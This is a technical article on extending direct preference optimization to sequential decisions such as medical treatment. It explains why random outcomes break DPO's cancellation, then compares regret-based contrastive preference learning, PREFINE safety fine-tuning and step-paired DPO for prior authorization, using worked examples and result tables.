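DPO works for text because two replies to the same prompt share an unknown term, which cancels when they are compared. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, repeat the derivation one token at a time, which shows what it depends on. For the best policy π* and reference policy ρ,

β log(π*(a|s) / ρ(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s),

where s′ is the state that follows action a, and V is the total future reward that the best policy can expect from a state, after KL costs. Adding this up over a whole trajectory cancels every V except the first:

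total reward = V(s₀) + Σ β log(π*(a|s) / ρ(a|s)).

Two replies to one prompt start from the same state s₀, so V(s₀) cancels as well, which leaves DPO's usual formula.

The second step works because text is deterministic. Adding a token to a sentence always produces the same longer sentence. A patient's response to a dose is partly random, so V(s′) in the first equation becomes an average over the possible responses. The actual response will be better or worse than this average, and the differences no longer cancel:

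total reward = starting condition + decisions + luck.

The table shows two invented patients. The "decisions" column is the sum of the β log terms, which is what DPO trains.

| Patient | Starting condition | Decisions | Luck | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | −1 | +1 | 8 |
| Second | 4 | +1 | −2 | 3 |

A rater who looks at the results prefers the first course. DPO would attribute the whole 5-point difference to the decisions and make the first patient's treatment more likely, although the second patient's was better. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem that chance sometimes leads a poor policy to a good state and the best policy to a bad one.

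### Judging decisions instead of results

In the usual model, a rater prefers the clip with the higher total reward. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) assumes instead that the rater prefers the clip with less regret. The regret of an action is the future reward a person can expect to lose by taking it instead of acting optimally.

The two assumptions differ most when the reward comes late. If a robot earns a reward only on reaching a goal, two clips that end before the goal have the same total reward, but a clip in which the robot moves away from the goal has more regret than one in which it moves towards it. Similarly, two six-hour extracts from a hospital stay have the same survival reward if the patient is alive at the end of both, but a doctor may still see that one team gave antibiotics promptly and the other did not.

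Regret leaves out the starting condition, because it compares each action with the best one available in that state. It also leaves out luck, because it uses expected results. If the best policy also earns a small bonus for keeping its choices varied, the negative of an action's regret equals α log π*(a|s), where α is the size of the bonus. Ignoring discounting, this gives

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α Σ log π(a|s) over A − α Σ log π(a|s) over B).

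Suppose α is 1 and the policy gives the two doses in course A probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the two in course B probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5. Multiplying the probabilities within each course gives 0.20 for A and 0.10 for B, so the predicted chance that the rater prefers A is 0.20/0.30, or 67%. If the rater chooses A, training makes A's doses more likely relative to B's. The method needs no reward model, and the two courses can start from different states.

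This method depends on raters judging decisions rather than outcomes. A doctor who knows that a patient died may find it hard to rate the treatment as if the outcome were still unknown. Tan and colleagues instructed their language model to score discharge summaries mainly by outcome, so its scores would not suit this method.

Hejna and colleagues' main tests could not reveal such a problem. The preferences followed the assumption by design, because a program labelled the clips using an expert policy's estimates of regret. With these labels, the method did better on most of six simulated robot-arm tasks than one that first learns a reward. A smaller test used real human preferences about simulated walking and hopping robots. The table compares the method with two others that learn a reward first, and higher scores are better.

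| Robot and records | Human comparisons | Standard reward model | Transformer reward model | Contrastive preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, skilled | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Walker, skilled | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Hopper, mixed | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |
| Walker, mixed | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |

The method had one clear win and one clear loss. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the preferences in the last row did not follow regret, because one person made them using preplanned rules. A clinician who follows a protocol when comparing treatments might cause the same problem.

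Cho and colleagues also object that contrastive preference learning treats every recorded action as if the best possible care followed it. Suppose an operation is the better treatment for patients who receive good physiotherapy afterwards, and a drug is better for those who do not. If one hospital provides physiotherapy and another does not, their records will favour different treatments. A method that ignores where each record came from will treat this difference as chance. Cho's team therefore labels each trajectory with the policy that produced it. Hospital records do not contain such labels, so researchers would have to estimate how each group of clinicians makes decisions.

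### Two actions from the same state

*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) aims to make an existing policy safer using a few recorded trajectories labelled safe or unsafe. It keeps DPO's loss and constructs pairs of actions from the same state, like two replies to one prompt. At each recorded state, the policy proposes its own action. If the trajectory was safe, the recorded action counts as preferred, and if it was unsafe, the proposal does. An additional term trains the policy to imitate the safe trajectories.

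This removes differences in starting state, but luck still affects the label, because the label depends on how the recorded trajectory turned out. If a patient recovers despite a poor dose, PREFINE will prefer that dose to whatever the policy proposes. The proposed action is never carried out, so it may be the safer one even when the label marks it as worse. Verma and colleagues measured the share of contradictory labels in two tasks. During training, it fell from about 70% to 62% in one and from 54% to 38% in the other.

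The PREFINE experiments used 12 simulated control tasks, with 100 safe and 20 unsafe trajectories for each. The labels came from a cost threshold rather than human raters.

| Policy | Tasks within the safety limit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0 of 12 | 0.87 |
| Imitation of safe trajectories only | 6 of 12 | 0.57 |
| PREFINE | 11 of 12 | 0.65 |

The comparisons therefore added something that imitation alone did not. The average reward fell by about a quarter, although Verma and colleagues describe the original performance as preserved. Without the imitation term, the reward collapsed within 10,000 training steps.

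In *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2025) have the policy propose both actions. Their method compares the two using estimated rewards and how closely each action resembles recorded behaviour. It needs no raters, but the records must already include rewards.

### Episodes longer than the recorded ones

Even without random responses, DPO can fail on sequences. Sharifullin, Gorshkov and Clay (2026), in *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization*, applied DPO to prior authorization, in which US insurers approve a medical procedure before paying for it. Their system chooses one passage at a time from 186 passages of coverage rules and stops when it has enough evidence for a decision. Choosing a given passage always has the same effect.

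The training episodes were 3 to 8 steps long, but the system could take up to 20 steps in the test. DPO on whole episodes failed on episodes longer than those in training, although the researchers give no figures for this. They then paired individual actions, matching the first step of a better episode with the first step of a worse one, and so on. This version made the correct decision for 92% of 200 test requests after an average of 10.6 steps. Simple imitation was equally accurate but always took all 20 steps.

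Pairing actions by step number assumes that both actions were taken in the same state. By the third step, however, the two episodes have usually collected different passages, so the unknown terms in DPO do not cancel. The method also assumes that every action in the better episode was good. These assumptions did little harm here, but the requests were synthetic, and the program formed the preferences from a hand-written reward. In intensive care, one patient may leave after a few days and another after a month, and their third days may have little in common.

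A simulator could give DPO the common starting point that it needs and recorded pairs lack. It can run two treatments many times from the same patient state, as Cheng's team did for chemotherapy. Averaging the runs would remove most of the effect of luck, so a rater would compare typical results. But if the simulator has learned from confounded records that a useful drug is harmful, more runs will only make the wrong answer look more certain.
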